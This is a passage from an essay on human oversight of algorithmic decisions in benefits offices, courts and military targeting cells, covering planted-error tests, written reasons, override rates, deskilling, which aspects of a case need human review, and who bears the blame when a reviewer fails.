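Planted errors could help the caseworker in the earlier example whose more accurate system makes 50 mistakes in 10,000 recommendations, of which she catches five. Adding 200 planted errors would raise the share of errors in her queue from 0.5% to about 2.5%. Reviewing them would take about 17 hours a year at five minutes a case. But people who expect more errors also tend to reject more correct recommendations. If she caught 25 of the 50 real errors but her wrong overrides rose from 10 to 25, the office would be no better off than without her.

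The office would at least know how well she checks. It would also need a reliable filter to stop a planted refusal from reaching a real tenant.

Tests of this kind don't guarantee good work. In 2015, American news outlets reported that undercover testers had got banned items past airport security in 67 of 70 attempts, although airports had been testing screeners with fake weapon images for years. The undercover tests also covered body searches, where screeners get no such images.

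### Reasons, override rates and practice

Requiring written reasons makes a reviewer think about how she would defend her decision. In another experiment by Skitka and colleagues, people accountable for their accuracy or overall performance made fewer errors caused by automation bias. But if reviewers must give reasons only when they override the software, as Polish clerks were expected to, the rule encourages them to agree with it. Reviewers should give reasons whether they agree or not, at least for decisions that harm someone.

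Language models have weakened this measure, since a reviewer can now have one write the reasons she is supposed to give in her own words. Even reasons she writes herself may leave out what influenced her, as the federal judges' opinions in the war-crimes experiment did. A supervisor could instead ask her to explain a few randomly chosen decisions in conversation, without looking at the screen.

Published override rates let outsiders notice an office that never overrides its software. But as in Poland, the rate alone doesn't show whether staff are checking, and managers might respond by setting a quota for overrides. Publishing the share of planted errors that staff catch, and the share of their overrides that later review supports, would be much more informative and harder to game.

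Practice without software keeps skills from fading, as those of the Polish colonoscopy doctors may have. Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator in 2014. The pilots' hand-flying had held up fairly well, but they had more trouble with the thinking that automation usually did for them, such as keeping track of the plane's position without a map display. By analogy, a benefits official should practise judging whole cases, since filling in the form by hand would preserve the wrong skill. If the software is better than she is, she will make more mistakes on practice days, so the office should have someone check those decisions before they take effect.

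### Which parts of a case need a person

A human needn't repeat all of the software's work. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, studied which parts of a decision to give to a person, using reviews of 3,408 papers submitted to a machine learning conference. A language model scored each paper on ten aspects, such as clarity and originality. Tan and her co-authors then looked for the aspects on which a human opinion would add most. Under their simplest model, the value of asking a person about one aspect is:

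value = (effect on the outcome)² × (variation in human judgments that the AI's scores can't predict)

Suppose a housing decision depends on income and hardship. In this invented example, income has an effect of 4, but software reads payslips well, so the unpredictable variation is only 0.1 and the value is 1.6. Hardship has an effect of 2 and an unpredictable variation of 3, so its value is 12. The caseworker should therefore spend her time on hardship.

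With GPT-5-mini's scores alone, a statistical model predicted a paper's average rating with a typical error of about 0.70 points on a ten-point scale. With human judgments on all ten aspects, the error was 0.481. With the AI's scores plus human judgments on three aspects (whether the evidence supported the claims, originality and significance), it was 0.475. Asking people to judge the aspects where the AI seemed likely to disagree with them the most worked worse. A formula can correct some disagreements without human input, for example by subtracting a point if an AI is always one point too generous.

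Tan and colleagues used a language model to extract the human judgments from old reviews rather than asking live reviewers, which probably makes the results look better than they would be in practice. The method also reproduces whatever past reviewers valued. It never asked a human about ethics, because under 4% of the reviews discussed the subject. Always asking a human about ethics added one question and barely changed accuracy. A legislature could likewise list matters, such as a risk of homelessness, that a person must always consider. Tan and colleagues also recommend full human reviews of randomly chosen cases and asking for the human's judgment before showing the AI's reasoning, but they didn't test either.

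### The human who takes the blame

All these measures assume that the human is there to improve the decision, but Crootof and colleagues object that she may be there only to absorb the blame. Adding a person to a machine creates problems such as poor handovers and misplaced trust, though legislators often assume it combines the strengths of both. If the rule ignores those problems, the person can become what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame when the system fails.

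Many American states require doctors who prescribe opioids to consult a database that uses an algorithm to score patients' risk. The company behind the score says it doesn't replace the doctor's judgment. But a doctor who prescribes opioids to a patient with a high score risks prosecution, and researchers worry that the tool wrongly flags some cancer patients.

Crootof and colleagues answer their own objection by saying that the rule should state what the human is there to do. They list nine possible roles, including correcting errors, giving reasons, protecting dignity, slowing the system down and preserving jobs. The role determines the powers the human needs. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result, while someone who explains a decision needs to understand how the system reached it but needn't be able to change it. If a legislature won't choose a role, it could make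 the designers state one, with lighter supervision for those who do so clearly and fines for those who refuse.

This is a good answer because a stated role can be tested. If the caseworker is there to catch errors, an inspector can plant some and see whether she catches them. If she is there to hear the tenant, the inspector should instead ask whether the tenant got to speak to her. It is a weaker answer to the worry about blame, because Crootof and colleagues themselves doubt that any designer will admit the human is there to take the liability.

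The law therefore also has to deal with liability. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that failures are often outside the human's control and that UK and EU law should avoid making her a scapegoat. *Humans Outside the Loop* proposes moving liability to the people who build and supply the system. One workable rule would make the agency answer for any wrong decision and the caseworker answer only for failing to do her checks, provided her caseload was within the legal limit. The claimant would still have somebody to hold responsible, and the agency would have a financial reason to give its staff enough time.

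### A court, a benefits office and a targeting cell

The measures suit some institutions better than others. In the table, a targeting cell is the military team that chooses what to attack.

| Measure | Court | Benefits office | Targeting cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban the recommendation | For risk scores and proposed outcomes | Only if the software is poor | For lists of named people |
| Human decides first | Every contested case | A random sample | Every planned strike |
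| Software can't refuse | Poor fit for disputes between two parties | Good fit, if money isn't capped | Software may block a strike, not start one |
| Caseload limit | Useful, but lengthens backlogs | Useful | Essential |
| Planted errors | In training run by the judges themselves | Yes | In exercises only |
| Two people | Serious cases | Fraud accusations and large debts | Every planned strike |
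| Written reasons | Already normal | For refusals | For later investigation |
| Override rates | By court, not by judge | Public | For a parliamentary committee |
| Practice without AI | Regularly | A few cases a week | Regularly, in exercises |

A rule that lets software grant claims but not refuse them makes little sense in court, because a ruling for a landlord, for example, is also a ruling against the tenant. Deciding before they see the software's answer suits judges best, since their independence makes it difficult for outsiders to test them and they already have to know the file. A judge could record her provisional result and main reasons before opening an AI draft, and an appeal court could check that note if a party claimed that software had decided the case. Publishing how often each judge overrides the software would be a mistake, because it would pressure judges to agree with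 it.

A benefits office handles thousands of similar cases, and experts can check its answers, so planted errors and random audits are cheap to use there. Once the software became accurate, reading every file twice would cost more than the mistakes it prevented.

In a targeting cell, an error kills people and the software's suggestions are hard to verify, so slow review is justified. Reviewing the 37,000 names that Lavender reportedly marked would take 18,500 hours at 30 minutes each, or about nine years for one officer, compared with five weeks at 20 seconds each. A commander could assign more officers or strike fewer people. The second officer should work from different intelligence, since confirming the same database entry again is not an independent check. Planting false targets in a live queue to test officers would be reckless, because a false target could be struck if the filter failed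 once. Defence against incoming missiles would need an exception from all these rules.
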